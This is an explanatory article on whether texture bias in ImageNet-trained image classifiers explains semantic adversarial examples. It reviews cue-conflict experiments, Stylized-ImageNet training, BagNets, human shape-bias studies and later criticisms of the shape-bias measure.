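# Texture bias in ImageNet-trained networks as an explanation of semantic adversarial vulnerability

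## What are texture bias and semantic adversarial examples?

Texture bias is the tendency of an image-recognition network to classify an object by its surface pattern rather than its shape when the two suggest different classes. A semantic adversarial example is an image altered, sometimes greatly, so that a network misclassifies the object but people still recognize it. Researchers have studied both mainly in networks trained on photographs, especially those in ImageNet. Texture bias could explain why some semantic adversarial examples work. If a network relies on surface pattern and people rely on shape, changing an object's surface pattern while preserving its shape should fool the network but not people.

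### Networks, images and what an image contains

ImageNet is a large set of labelled photographs. The commonly used version has more than a million training images in 1,000 classes, some of them narrow, such as tabby cat, golf cart and tench (a fish). For each training photograph, a network produces a score for every class, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the score of the correct class. This procedure doesn't specify which features of the image the network should use, so fur that occurs only on cats is as good a clue as the outline of a cat.

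A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across the image, each responding to a pattern in a patch a few pixels wide. Later layers filter the output of earlier ones, so their responses depend on larger and larger regions. The traditional view is that CNNs use this hierarchy to combine edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and parts into whole cars. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) called this the shape hypothesis and contrasted it with a texture hypothesis, which holds that object textures matter more to CNNs than global shapes do. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches and passes them through layers of attention, which let the representation of each patch draw on every other patch. It can therefore relate distant parts of the image from the first layer on.

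Geirhos and colleagues define texture as an image region with spatially stationary statistics, meaning that similar local patterns recur throughout it. Asphalt is an example, because a photograph of it would still look like asphalt if it were cut into squares and the squares were shuffled. Single man-made objects often have little texture in this sense, but large groups of them do. Many bottles side by side make a "bottle texture", and a packed car park would make a car texture.

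Shape is the arrangement of contours. Geirhos and colleagues include all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, not only its silhouette. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) separates global shape (the outline of a whole car) from local shape (the form of a wheel or a door), and treats colour as independent of both layout and texture. A greyscale print of a photograph loses only the colour. The boundary between shape and texture is not exact, since one wheel is a local shape but a wall of stacked wheels is a texture.

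To measure texture bias, researchers use cue-conflict images, synthetic pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a car with elephant skin. The shape-bias score is

shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions).

The score runs from 0 (all texture) to 1 (all shape) and excludes answers that match neither class. If a network classifies 100 images with conflicting shape and texture by their shape 20 times, by their texture 60 times and as something else 20 times, it scores 0.25. The score measures which cue a network prefers when the two conflict. Feature reliance measures how much accuracy a network loses when an experimenter suppresses one kind of information, for instance by smoothing away the texture and leaving the contours. Burgert and colleagues point out that the two measures can diverge, because a network may follow one cue in a conflict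 only because that cue is more salient there, yet depend on a different cue in ordinary photographs.

### The human shape bias

The evidence about people began with a 1988 study of word learning, in which the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed two- and three-year-olds and adults a small U-shaped wooden object, called it a "dax", and asked which other objects were daxes. According to Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog*, the alternatives included larger and smaller copies, copies in cloth or sponge, and objects of the same size and material with a different shape. Children and adults applied the word to objects of the same shape, even when the size or texture differed. Because the word and the object were both new, participants could not rely on earlier knowledge of either.

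van der Zee, Zulch and Mills (2012), in *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)*, gave a version of the test to a Border Collie who reliably knew the names of 43 toys. After ten minutes with a dax he generalised the word by size; after 39 days he tended to go by texture. One dog settles little, but he does make it harder to regard shape as the obvious thing for any learner of names to pick up.

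Children seem to acquire a bias toward shape as they learn to talk. In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) taught eight 17-month-olds invented names for four kinds of object over seven weekly sessions. Objects of the same kind shared a shape but differed in size, texture and colour. The children then heard new names for new objects and had to pick another object with the same name from three candidates, which matched the original only in shape, only in colour or only in texture. They chose by shape on 70% of trials, while eight untrained children did so on 34%, which is about chance. In a second experiment, toddlers who played with the same training objects without hearing names did not learn to group new objects by shape. On this account, people attend to shape when naming objects because most of the object names they learn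 early refer to things of similar shape. A network that learns its labels from different material, by a different procedure, could well attend to something else.

The 1988 study did not vary colour, although *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, which presented an early colour attack on classifiers, cites it for the claim that people categorise by shape rather than colour. Later experiments with toddlers support that claim better, and *Competition Between Object Topology and Surface Features* describes the bias as one of shape over colour, texture and size. The bias is also specific to naming. *Seeing the Forest but Naming the Trees* notes that young children do not show it in the same way when an experimenter merely asks them to find a matching object. The comparison with ImageNet classifiers is fair because they have to name what is in a picture, though extending a new word to other objects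 is a different task from recognising a familiar car.

### Adversarial examples, with and without a limit on pixels

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has modified to make a model err. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes it as similar to the original sample, by some measure of distance, yet able to change the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. Much depends on what "similar" means. The older answer compares pixels. Write x for the image, δ for the change and F(x) for the class that the network assigns. Hosseini and Poovendran state the usual problem as

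minimise ‖δ‖ subject to F(x + δ) ≠ F(x),

where ‖δ‖ is a norm, a single number for the size of the change. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. Other researchers fix a limit γ and look for the most harmful change within it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, write this as

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ γ,

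with y the true label and L the loss, the numerical penalty that training assigns to wrong answers. With an L∞ limit of 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a road pixel of value 120 can end up anywhere between 112 and 128. The road stays grey, and people still see a car because they can hardly see that anything has happened.

A tight limit of this kind is enough to preserve the label, but it is not necessary. Paint the whole road blue and many pixel values move by far more than 8, yet the car is still a car. Hosseini and Poovendran therefore replace the norm with a person. If Ω(x) is the label that human vision gives to x, the task is to

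find x* such that Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and F(x*) ≠ F(x).

The blue road example comes from *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019), which recoloured the road in a photograph of a car from grey to blue. The classifier then labelled the photograph a tench, although the car was in plain view. A texture attack on the same photograph would add the surface pattern of another class, perhaps fish scales, to the car and the road.

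Many authors call such attacks "unrestricted". *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses the word for attacks that change colour, rotation or style instead of adding small norm-bounded perturbations. The word is slightly misleading, because the altered picture must remain faithful to the meaning of the original, as *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) stresses. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) gives a stricter definition. The network must have classified the original correctly. Hosseini and Poovendran's looser wording lacks this condition, so under it an untouched photograph that the network misclassifies counts as an adversarial example with zero perturbation. *SCOOTER* also requires that the most common human label stay the same and that the network's answer differ from that label. People's average rating of how modified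 the picture looks may shift by no more than a small tolerance.

That last condition is stricter than the texture explanation requires. Bhattad and colleagues describe the colours that this version of their attack produces as unrealistic, so viewers of the blue road would probably recognise the car but also say that someone had altered the picture. The image is still a semantic adversarial example, because the alteration only has to leave the correct label unchanged.

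### What the attacker knows, and which robustness counts

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, and can calculate how each change to the image would affect the class scores. NIST assumes such a powerful attacker in order to test a system against the worst case. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered image on a substitute network and then tries it on the target. If someone recolours the road to fool a particular CNN, and a vision transformer still classifies the image as "car", the transformer may be robust to recolouring, or it may fail on different colours from the CNN. To find out, researchers need to compute an attack on the transformer itself.

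Robustness also has two meanings, and a network can be robust in one sense but not the other. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) defines corruption robustness as average-case performance over a set of common corruptions, and adversarial robustness as worst-case performance on small perturbations tailored to the classifier. Zhang and colleagues express the average case for a single image as the probability that F(x + δ) = y when δ is drawn at random from a stated distribution. The same contrast applies to colour. If the road is tinted in 360 ways, one for each degree of the colour wheel, and a network errs on three of them, its average-case accuracy on this photograph is 357/360, above 99%. Its worst-case accuracy is zero, because an attacker needs only one bad tint. In practice, "worst case" means the most damaging change that a search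 has found, so a weak search makes a network look safer than it is.

Adversarial training, the standard defence, generates attacked versions of the training images at each step, pairs them with their correct labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on them. The attacks are usually pixel changes under an Lp limit, and turning a road blue changes the pixels far more than any such limit allows.

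### The explanation as four claims

Researchers developed the two halves of the explanation separately. Hosseini and Poovendran chose colour shifts because people go by shape, and they believed that ImageNet-trained networks had a shape bias as well. Geirhos and colleagues argued the opposite about networks, and Bhattad and colleagues then cited that finding as background to their texture attack. Together these ideas amount to four claims:

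1. Networks decide largely by texture.
2. People decide by shape.
3. Colour and texture attacks alter what networks use and spare what people use.
4. This mismatch, and not some other weakness, produces the errors.

The claims can fail independently. A network might choose texture in every cue-conflict image and still lose little accuracy when texture is removed. The first claim would then be true of the network's preference but not of its reliance. The blue road casts doubt on the third claim. Changing hue without changing brightness leaves the grain of the asphalt intact, so strictly speaking the attack does not alter texture. Either networks use colour as well as texture, or recolouring works through some other mechanism. The attack also changed the road and not the car, so a network that uses the background as a clue to the object could make the same mistake whatever its balance of shape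 and texture.

This is why the fourth claim is the hardest to establish. NIST mentions a broader explanation, that adversarial examples arise because models rely on fragile features that do not match human perception. Texture could be one of many such features, and a white-box attacker will exploit whichever is easiest to disturb.

A toy model shows what the four claims predict. Let the network choose between "car" and "tench" by the margin

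M = w·T + (1 − w)·S,

where T is how strongly the texture favours "car", S is how strongly the shape does, and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on texture. The network answers "car" as long as M is positive. An attack of the kind that the third claim describes can lower T by some amount D and cannot touch S, so it succeeds when w·D exceeds M. Let T and S both equal 1 in the original photograph, which makes M equal to 1 for any w. A network with w = 0.8 then fails once D passes 1.25, and a network with w = 0.2 holds out until D passes 5. So a network with less texture bias should resist colour and texture attacks better than one with more, provided the two are equally accurate on clean images.

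This condition matters because without it, the result of the comparison can depend on the measure used. Suppose one network classifies 80% of clean images correctly and another 60%, and an attack reduces both to 40%. Their accuracy under attack is equal, but the first network has lost half of its correct answers and the second a third.

If networks with high shape-bias scores were no harder to fool, at least one of the claims would be wrong, or the score would be a poor measure of w. If they were harder to fool, that would be weaker evidence than it looks, because whatever lowers w may change other things too. For example, one way to lower w is to train on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet with each photograph repainted in the style of a random painting so that texture no longer predicts the class. A network trained on it has also seen many cars in strange colours, and that alone might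 be why a blue road doesn't fool it.

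## How was it found that ImageNet-trained CNNs prefer texture?

The idea that networks decide by texture grew out of attempts to synthesize textures. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted to generate new samples of a texture from a single example, and for this they needed a description that ignores where things are in the picture. They passed the example through VGG-19, a 19-layer CNN trained on ImageNet, and recorded how strongly each filter responded at each position. For every pair of filters i and j in a layer, they then computed

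G_ij = Σ_k F_ik · F_jk,

where F_ik is the response of filter i at position k. The full table of these sums is the layer's Gram matrix. Suppose one filter responds to stripes and another to orange, and their responses at three positions are (2, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 3). The entry for this pair is 2·1 + 0·0 + 1·3 = 5. If the three positions trade places, the sum is still 5. The matrix therefore records that stripes and orange occur together, as they do on a tiger, but not where on the tiger they are.

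This description is nearly enough to identify objects. Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which only takes weighted sums of its inputs, on the Gram matrices of VGG-19's last pooling layer. The correct class was among the classifier's five highest-scoring answers for 87.7% of ImageNet validation images, against 88.6% for the full network. This "top-5" accuracy is the usual measure on ImageNet because many of its classes are hard to tell apart. The result is weaker evidence for texture than it looks, because filters in late layers respond to large regions of the image. A single filter's response can therefore encode a good deal of shape information before the sum over positions discards the layout.

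### Networks that see only small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, closed this loophole by limiting how much of the image any filter could respond to. They replaced many of the 3×3 filters in ResNet-50, a common 50-layer CNN, with 1×1 filters. Each output of the resulting "BagNet" depends on a patch of 9×9, 17×17 or 33×33 pixels in a 224×224 image. The BagNet computes a score for every class from each patch, averages the scores over the image and outputs the class with the highest average. Averaging ignores position, so five loose wheels would count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a whole bicycle.

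With 17-pixel patches, each about 0.6% of the image, the BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 80.5%, which matches AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches it reached 87.6%. The highest-scoring patches suggest that the BagNets often recognized a tench by fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to photograph this fish while holding it up, and flamingos by their beaks. Fingers and beaks are small shapes rather than textures, so BagNets show that local information, including both texture and local shape, is enough for most of ImageNet.

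BagNets can only classify images by adding up evidence from separate patches, so Brendel and Bethge tested whether standard CNNs behave similarly. When they scrambled images by texture synthesis, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images very hard to recognise. They also masked patches one at a time and then all together. If a network only adds up evidence from separate patches, the effect of masking them together equals the sum of the individual effects. VGG-16 came close to this for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks such as ResNet-152 deviated more. The comparison with BagNets is therefore best supported for VGG networks and weaker for later ones.

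### Building an image whose shape and texture disagree

If texture and other local cues are enough to classify most photographs, a network may use them, but it may also use shape. Geirhos and colleagues first removed cues from images and found that networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and worse still on edge drawings. But a network trained only on photographs could fail on a line drawing because the drawing is unfamiliar, so they turned to cue-conflict images, which resemble photographs more closely.

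They made these with style transfer, a method that Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, had built on their texture model. It takes one image for content, say a photograph of a cat, and another for style, say a close-up of elephant skin. Starting from random noise, an algorithm adjusts the pixels step by step to reduce

L = α · L_content + β · L_style.

The content loss compares the filter responses of the new image with those of the cat, position by position, in one fairly late layer of VGG-19, which pulls the layout toward the cat. The style loss compares Gram matrices with those of the elephant skin in several layers, from early to late, which pulls local patterns toward elephant skin regardless of their position. The weights α and β set the balance between the two losses, and usually no image satisfies both perfectly. Gatys and colleagues note that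 style in this sense includes colour as well as local structure, so a cue-conflict image also takes its colours from the texture's class.

Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories (cats, dogs, bears, elephants, birds, cars, trucks, bicycles, boats, airplanes, bottles, knives, ovens, chairs, clocks and keyboards). They added 48 texture images, three per category. They replaced any picture that one or more of the study's four networks misclassified, since there would be little point in transferring a texture that the networks could not classify correctly. They then made five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of shape and texture, 1,280 in all. The 80 images whose shape and texture come from the same category, such as a bicycle with a bicycle texture, don't count toward the score.

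ResNet-50's response to the cat with elephant skin illustrates the main result. The network classified the original photograph as a tabby cat with 71.1% confidence. For the version with elephant skin, its top prediction was Indian elephant, at 63.9%, and none of its top three predictions was a cat.

### People and networks on the same images

Ten people classified the 1,280 images in a dark booth. In each trial, they saw a fixation square and then the image for 200 milliseconds. (The main text gives 300, but the total trial time in the appendix adds up only with 200.) A noise pattern then covered the screen for another 200 milliseconds, to limit the feedback processing that people can do and a feedforward network cannot. Participants had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Geirhos and colleagues asked them to choose the category they saw and told them there was no right or wrong answer.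 For the networks, the researchers mapped ImageNet's 1,000 classes onto the same 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

An invented set of seven answers shows how the scoring works:

| Shape | Texture | Answer | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | elephant | elephant | texture |
| car | clock | clock | texture |
| chair | dog | dog | texture |
| bottle | bear | bottle | shape |
| airplane | oven | knife | dropped |
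| bird | keyboard | truck | dropped |
| bicycle | bicycle | bicycle | dropped (no conflict) |

The shape-bias score is 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25. If the two wrong answers counted as well, shape would account for one answer in six. A network that chose shape once, texture three times and something else on a thousand further images would also score 0.25, so the score doesn't measure how often the network recognized either cue. The share of answers left out is large for real networks. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained a ResNet-50 that chose the shape on 11.7% of these images and the texture on 48.4%. Its score is 11.7 / 60.1, or 0.195, which excludes the other 40% of answers.

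People scored 0.96, and all four networks scored below 0.5. The last column of the table gives the scores that Geirhos and colleagues later obtained for versions of the networks in PyTorch, a different software library. Hermann and colleagues reported these later scores.

| | Original score | Score in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | |
| AlexNet | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.31 | |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
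| VGG-16 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

ResNet-50 ran in PyTorch from the start, so its score is unchanged, but AlexNet went from nearly balanced to strongly texture-biased with no change in its basic design. The preference for texture is consistent across networks, but a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between two of them may come from how they were implemented and trained.

Several control experiments support the contrast between CNNs and people. Participants told to ignore texture answered almost exactly like those given neutral instructions, which suggests that people use shape by default. Participants told to ignore shape and name the texture still leaned toward shape. They named the correct texture on only 14.2% of trials, according to Hermann and colleagues' analysis of those data, against 6.25% for guessing. Either shape is very hard to ignore, or people cannot easily tell what the transferred textures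 are. The networks' texture bias also appeared in a very deep CNN (ResNet-152), a densely connected one (DenseNet-121) and a very compact one (SqueezeNet), as well as in a ResNet-101 trained on a different set of photographs, Open Images.

In one control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues cut textures to the outline of an object instead of using style transfer. People still went by shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker. The size of the bias therefore depends partly on how shape and texture are combined in the images. Later researchers raised this and other objections to the test.

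### Local edges and whole outlines

Baker, Lu and colleagues, a group of psychologists in Los Angeles, independently ran a similar experiment, reported in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018). They filled 40 silhouettes with the surface of another object, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball, and gave them to VGG-19, which could answer with any of its 1,000 classes. Its first choice matched the shape five times, the texture four times and neither 31 times. The shape-bias formula gives 5/9, or 0.56, a slight preference for shape, but nine answers are far too few to rely on. Baker and colleagues instead compared the probabilities the network assigned to the shape and texture labels. The texture label had the higher probability for 23 images and the shape label for 17.

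The shape's label was ahead of the texture's for 14 of 20 man-made objects but only 3 of 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggest that training may favour texture for animals because a leopard's fur, for example, varies little while its outline changes with every pose, whereas a sofa can have any pattern. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2023) later summarized the experiment as showing that networks went by texture when the cues conflicted. That overstates the result, since the texture's label was ahead for only 23 of the 40 objects.

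Their other experiments test shape alone and are more informative. Neither VGG-19 nor AlexNet gave the right first answer for any of 20 glass figurines or 40 outline drawings, all of which people name easily. VGG-19 did better on black silhouettes, placing the correct class in its top five for 20 of 40. This fell to seven when the figures were white on black and nine when they were red on white. A red silhouette of a cannon was classified as a "fire engine". The networks could evidently use some information from contours, but changing the silhouettes' uniform colour was enough to disrupt this.

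Baker and colleagues took six silhouettes that VGG-19 recognized and altered them in two ways. First, they rearranged the parts of each object, which destroyed the overall outline but kept most of the local edges. VGG-19's top five guesses still included the correct class for five of the six objects, and included "sweatshirt" for the sixth, a shirt. Ten people who saw each picture for one second named 23% correctly. Second, the researchers kept the overall outline but gave it a sawtooth edge. VGG-19 failed on all six, while another ten people named 92% correctly. Baker and colleagues conclude that such networks use local shape features but have no access to global shape.

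Six pictures and one network are little evidence for such a general conclusion. The sawtooth edge may also have acted as a texture while removing local shape, since several of the network's answers were curly-haired dogs, such as poodles. Still, the scrambling result agrees well with what Brendel and Bethge found in VGG-16. It also complicates the explanation's first claim, that networks classify largely by texture. A network that does not use global outlines could rely on texture, on the shapes of small parts, or on both. An attack that changes only texture would do less harm to a network that relies on the shapes of small parts than to one that relies on texture.

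### Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that ImageNet caused the preference for texture. If local patterns are enough to get the labels right, training does little to make a network learn anything harder. They built Stylized-ImageNet to test this.

The iterative method behind the cue-conflict images was too slow for more than a million photographs, so they used adaptive instance normalization, or AdaIN. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, replaced the long search over pixels with one calculation. The first layers of VGG-19 turn a photograph x and a painting y into filter responses. For each filter, AdaIN computes

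AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y),

where μ is the filter's mean response over the whole image and σ is its standard deviation. A second network, the decoder, turns the result back into a picture. Take a filter for a certain kind of brushstroke, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in the photograph, and mean 5 and standard deviation 2 in the painting. A position where the photograph's response is 3 ends up at 2 · (3 − 2)/1 + 5 = 7. Every response moves to the painting's range, but positions that were above average stay above average, and this preserves the layout. The method is nearly a thousand times faster than the original. It also meant that the training images came from a different technique than the test images, so a network couldn't do well on the test by having adapted to one particular kind of style transfer.

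Geirhos and colleagues repainted each ImageNet photograph once, at full strength, in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. Because the choice doesn't depend on the label, thick blue brushstrokes are as likely to cover a lemur as a car. Texture therefore no longer helps to predict the class, but the outline still does. On the *Stylized ImageNet* project page, Geirhos describes the local textures as heavily distorted and the global shapes as "(more or less) intact".

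BagNets provided a check on whether this had worked. With 9-pixel patches, a BagNet reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy when trained and tested on ImageNet, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet. With 33-pixel patches, the figures were 86.4% and 48.9%. An unrestricted ResNet-50 reached 92.9% and 79.0%. Small patches are much less useful in the stylized images, but this could reflect the loss of local shape as well as texture, since a 33-pixel patch can hold an eye or a beak and heavy brushwork can blur those too. Stylized-ImageNet probably discourages networks from relying on either.

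Training on stylized images raised ResNet-50's shape-bias score from 0.22 to 0.81, even though the network had started from ImageNet-trained weights. The retrained network also had a top-5 accuracy of 82.6% on ordinary photographs, whereas the ImageNet-trained network reached only 16.4% on stylized images. However, its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet was 60.2%, down from 76.1%. Training on both sets together and then fine-tuning on ImageNet reversed this loss. The resulting network, called Shape-ResNet, had a top-1 accuracy of 76.7% and also improved object detection on another dataset.

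The claim that attracted most interest was that training on stylized images made the network more robust. Geirhos and colleagues tested the stylized-trained network on photographs with noise, low contrast and other distortions that were absent from its training. It did better than the ImageNet-trained network on almost all of them and came close to human performance. Blur was the exception, perhaps because paintings have many sharp edges. They suggested that the network improved because noise, rain and snow easily corrupt local texture but leave an object's shape intact.

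The results on ImageNet-C, a benchmark with 15 kinds of corruption, fit this explanation less well. Training on both ordinary and stylized images lowered the average error from 76.7 to 69.3, with improvements on 13 of the 15 kinds. But the network trained on stylized images alone, which had a shape-bias score of 0.81, had an average error of 77.3, slightly worse than ordinary training. It did better on noise but worse on blur, brightness and image compression. If shape bias were the source of the robustness, this network should have done best. All these results also concern average-case robustness, not worst-case robustness.

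### Where the preference comes from

Training on stylized images showed that a CNN can learn to prefer shape, but it didn't show which part of ordinary training makes it prefer texture. To find out, Hermann and colleagues first trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with both a shape label and a texture label, using one or the other as the right answer. The cleanest comparison used Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter form a large letter, such as an H made of Ts. The two tasks use the same 26 letters and differ only in scale. Both networks learned to classify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet learned it faster and from fewer examples. The design of a CNN therefore doesn't prevent it from classifying by shape.

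The way images are cropped during training turned out to matter. Standard practice is to cut a random rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of each photograph and enlarge it to the full input size. A crop from a picture of a car may contain a door and half a wheel, and its label is still "car". The paint and the rubber are there, but the outline isn't, so texture becomes the more reliable clue. Hermann and colleagues compared this with crops from the centre, which keep more of the object. Random cropping made every network they tested more biased toward texture:

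| | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| VGG-16 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Centre crops also reduced accuracy, from 76.6% to 70.7% for ResNet-50, presumably because random crops give a network more varied examples. This drop does not seem to explain the weaker preference for texture, because the centre-crop version of Inception-ResNet v2 recognized more shapes than the random-crop version at every stage of training, including stages at which the two were equally accurate.

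Changing the appearance of the training images had the opposite effect to random cropping. Hermann and colleagues applied each change to half of the images. Colour distortion raised ResNet-50's score from 0.195 to 0.258, Gaussian blur raised it to 0.252 and Gaussian noise to 0.307. Rotating images by quarter turns had no effect. Combining the changes raised the score further, as the next table shows. Its last column gives accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the ImageNet classes.

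| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 0.195 | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 0.258 | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 0.307 | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 0.361 | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 0.487 | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + changes to 75% of images | 0.552 | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + three times as long | 0.622 | 71.1% | 30.5% |

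The last two networks prefer shape, and neither was trained on stylized images. A higher shape-bias score doesn't always mean that a network has become better at recognizing objects without their texture. Colour distortion alone brought most of the improvement on sketches while raising the score by only 0.06, and the final two steps raised it by 0.135 with no further improvement. Part of the gain from colour distortion may just reflect practice with missing colour, since the procedure turns some of the images grey.

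Another possible source of the texture bias is the training task. ImageNet contains many dog breeds with similar outlines, so a network may need to use fur to distinguish them. Hermann and colleagues tested this with networks that had learned their features without class labels. One task was to detect whether a photograph had been rotated, for which fur is little help because it looks much the same upside down. With a new classifier on top, the ResNet-50 trained this way scored 0.32, against 0.22 for ordinary training, and the AlexNet scored 0.47 against 0.30. Another label-free task, matching altered copies of the same image, lowered ResNet-50's score to 0.14. The best of these methods, SimCLR, reached 0.37, but a network trained with labels on the same kinds of altered images reached 0.40. The alterations therefore seem to explain SimCLR's score better than the absence of labels does.

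Architecture had a smaller effect than the training images. A version of ResNet-50 with local attention in place of convolution scored 0.20, against 0.23 for the convolutional original. The attention version still processed small neighbourhoods and was not a vision transformer. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system scored 0.15, 0.20 and 0.37, no better overall than ordinary CNNs. Among 16 accurate ImageNet models trained in the same way, those with higher accuracy also tended to have more shape bias. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) found the same trend in more than 600 models, including both CNNs and vision transformers, with large differences between families. Better designs tend to extract more shape. In the table above, accuracy instead falls as shape bias rises, because changing the training images to force a given design toward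 shape lowers its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

Finally, Hermann and colleagues tested whether texture-biased networks lack information about shape or have it but don't use it. They froze ImageNet-trained networks and trained linear classifiers to read the shape or the texture of cue-conflict images from the internal responses. From AlexNet's last convolutional layer, a classifier identified the shape for 77.9% of images and the texture for 65.6% (chance is 6.25%). For ResNet-50, just before it averages its responses over all positions, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. These results are hard to reconcile with Baker and colleagues' view that such networks don't represent global shape at all. A BagNet with 17-pixel patches learned the shape labels of these images less well than the texture labels, which suggests that larger features, not just local ones, help identify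 the shapes. In both AlexNet and ResNet-50, shape was harder to read from the layers after these, so part of the preference for texture arises late, as the network turns its features into a classification.

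## Does the cue-conflict test show what networks rely on?

Shape and texture agree in ordinary photographs, where a network that follows texture in a conflict may well use both. The cue-conflict test can't detect this, because every image that counts toward the score contains a disagreement. A preference for texture on the test is therefore not yet evidence that networks rely on texture. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) likewise describes the result as a measure of which cue dominates under disagreement, "rather than how much ordinary recognition depends on each feature".

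### Objections to the images and the answer buttons

Burgert and colleagues object that style transfer copies more than texture into a cue-conflict image. It also copies colour and pieces of the texture image's contours. In one of their examples, parts of a chair's shape are still visible in a boat given the chair's texture. A network that classifies this image as a chair may be relying on the surface texture, the colour or the shape of a part, but the score counts all three as texture decisions.

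Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested how cleanly style transfer separates shape from texture. They ranked classes by how often networks recognized their shapes in cue-conflict images, then compared this ranking with those for plain silhouettes and edge drawings. If style transfer preserved shape as a whole, the cue-conflict ranking should have resembled both, but it resembled only the one for edge drawings. The ranking of classes by texture should have been unrelated to the silhouette and edge rankings, but it correlated with them to some extent. Cue-conflict images therefore seem to set the local contours of one class against a mixture of texture and local contours from another, and they give little evidence about whether networks use whole outlines.

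The texture also covers the whole picture. In an image of an airplane with the texture of a clock, clock patterns fill the sky as well as the airplane. CNNs pool evidence from all positions, so a pattern that appears everywhere has an advantage over a contour that appears once. Geirhos and colleagues found a weaker texture bias when textures were cut to an object's outline, which is consistent with this objection.

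The last objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, so someone unsure of what to report may have looked for the silhouette that matched. Burgert and colleagues did not repeat the cue-conflict test with other buttons, so the size of this effect is unknown. Kim and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They showed 22 people sample photographs of each class, then asked them to name both the shape and the texture of cue-conflict images. Participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. In the original study, participants told to name the texture were correct only 14.2% of the time. The two procedures differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the earlier figure probably understates how well people can see these textures. People were still much better at naming shape, so the objection does little to weaken the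 claim that they decide by shape.

### What the score leaves out

Kim and colleagues also object that the shape-bias score does not show how often a network recognizes either cue. A network that classifies 8% of images by shape and 2% by texture scores 0.8, as does one that classifies 80% by shape and 20% by texture. The score can therefore rise because a network has become worse at recognizing textures but no better at recognizing shapes. For example, when Kim and colleagues progressively reduced the precision of several ResNets' weights from 32 bits to 2, the shape-bias scores rose, although the networks lost accuracy on ImageNet and responded less to both shapes and textures presented alone.

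The results also depend on which answers are permitted. If a network's first three choices for an image are rabbit, cat and dog, but only cat and dog are permitted, its answer becomes "cat" and it gets credit for a cue it ranked second. With all 1,000 classes permitted, CNNs named the correct shape for an average of 4% of the cue-conflict images and the correct texture for 21%. With the restricted set, the figures were 20% and 30%. For ResNet-50, however, the shape-bias score hardly changed (0.19 with all classes, 0.22 with the restricted set). The restriction exaggerates how often networks recognize the cues, but at least in this network it does not create the preference for texture.

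### Taking one cue away at a time

To measure reliance directly, Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicts and removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs. They used 800 images, 50 for each of 16 categories, and made four altered versions of each. To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares. To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid. A bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but tends to keep strong edges, reduced texture, and a conversion to greyscale removed colour. The result for each version is the relative accuracy,

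accuracy on altered images / accuracy on original images.

A network that classifies 95% of the originals and 76% of the filtered images correctly has a relative accuracy of 80%.

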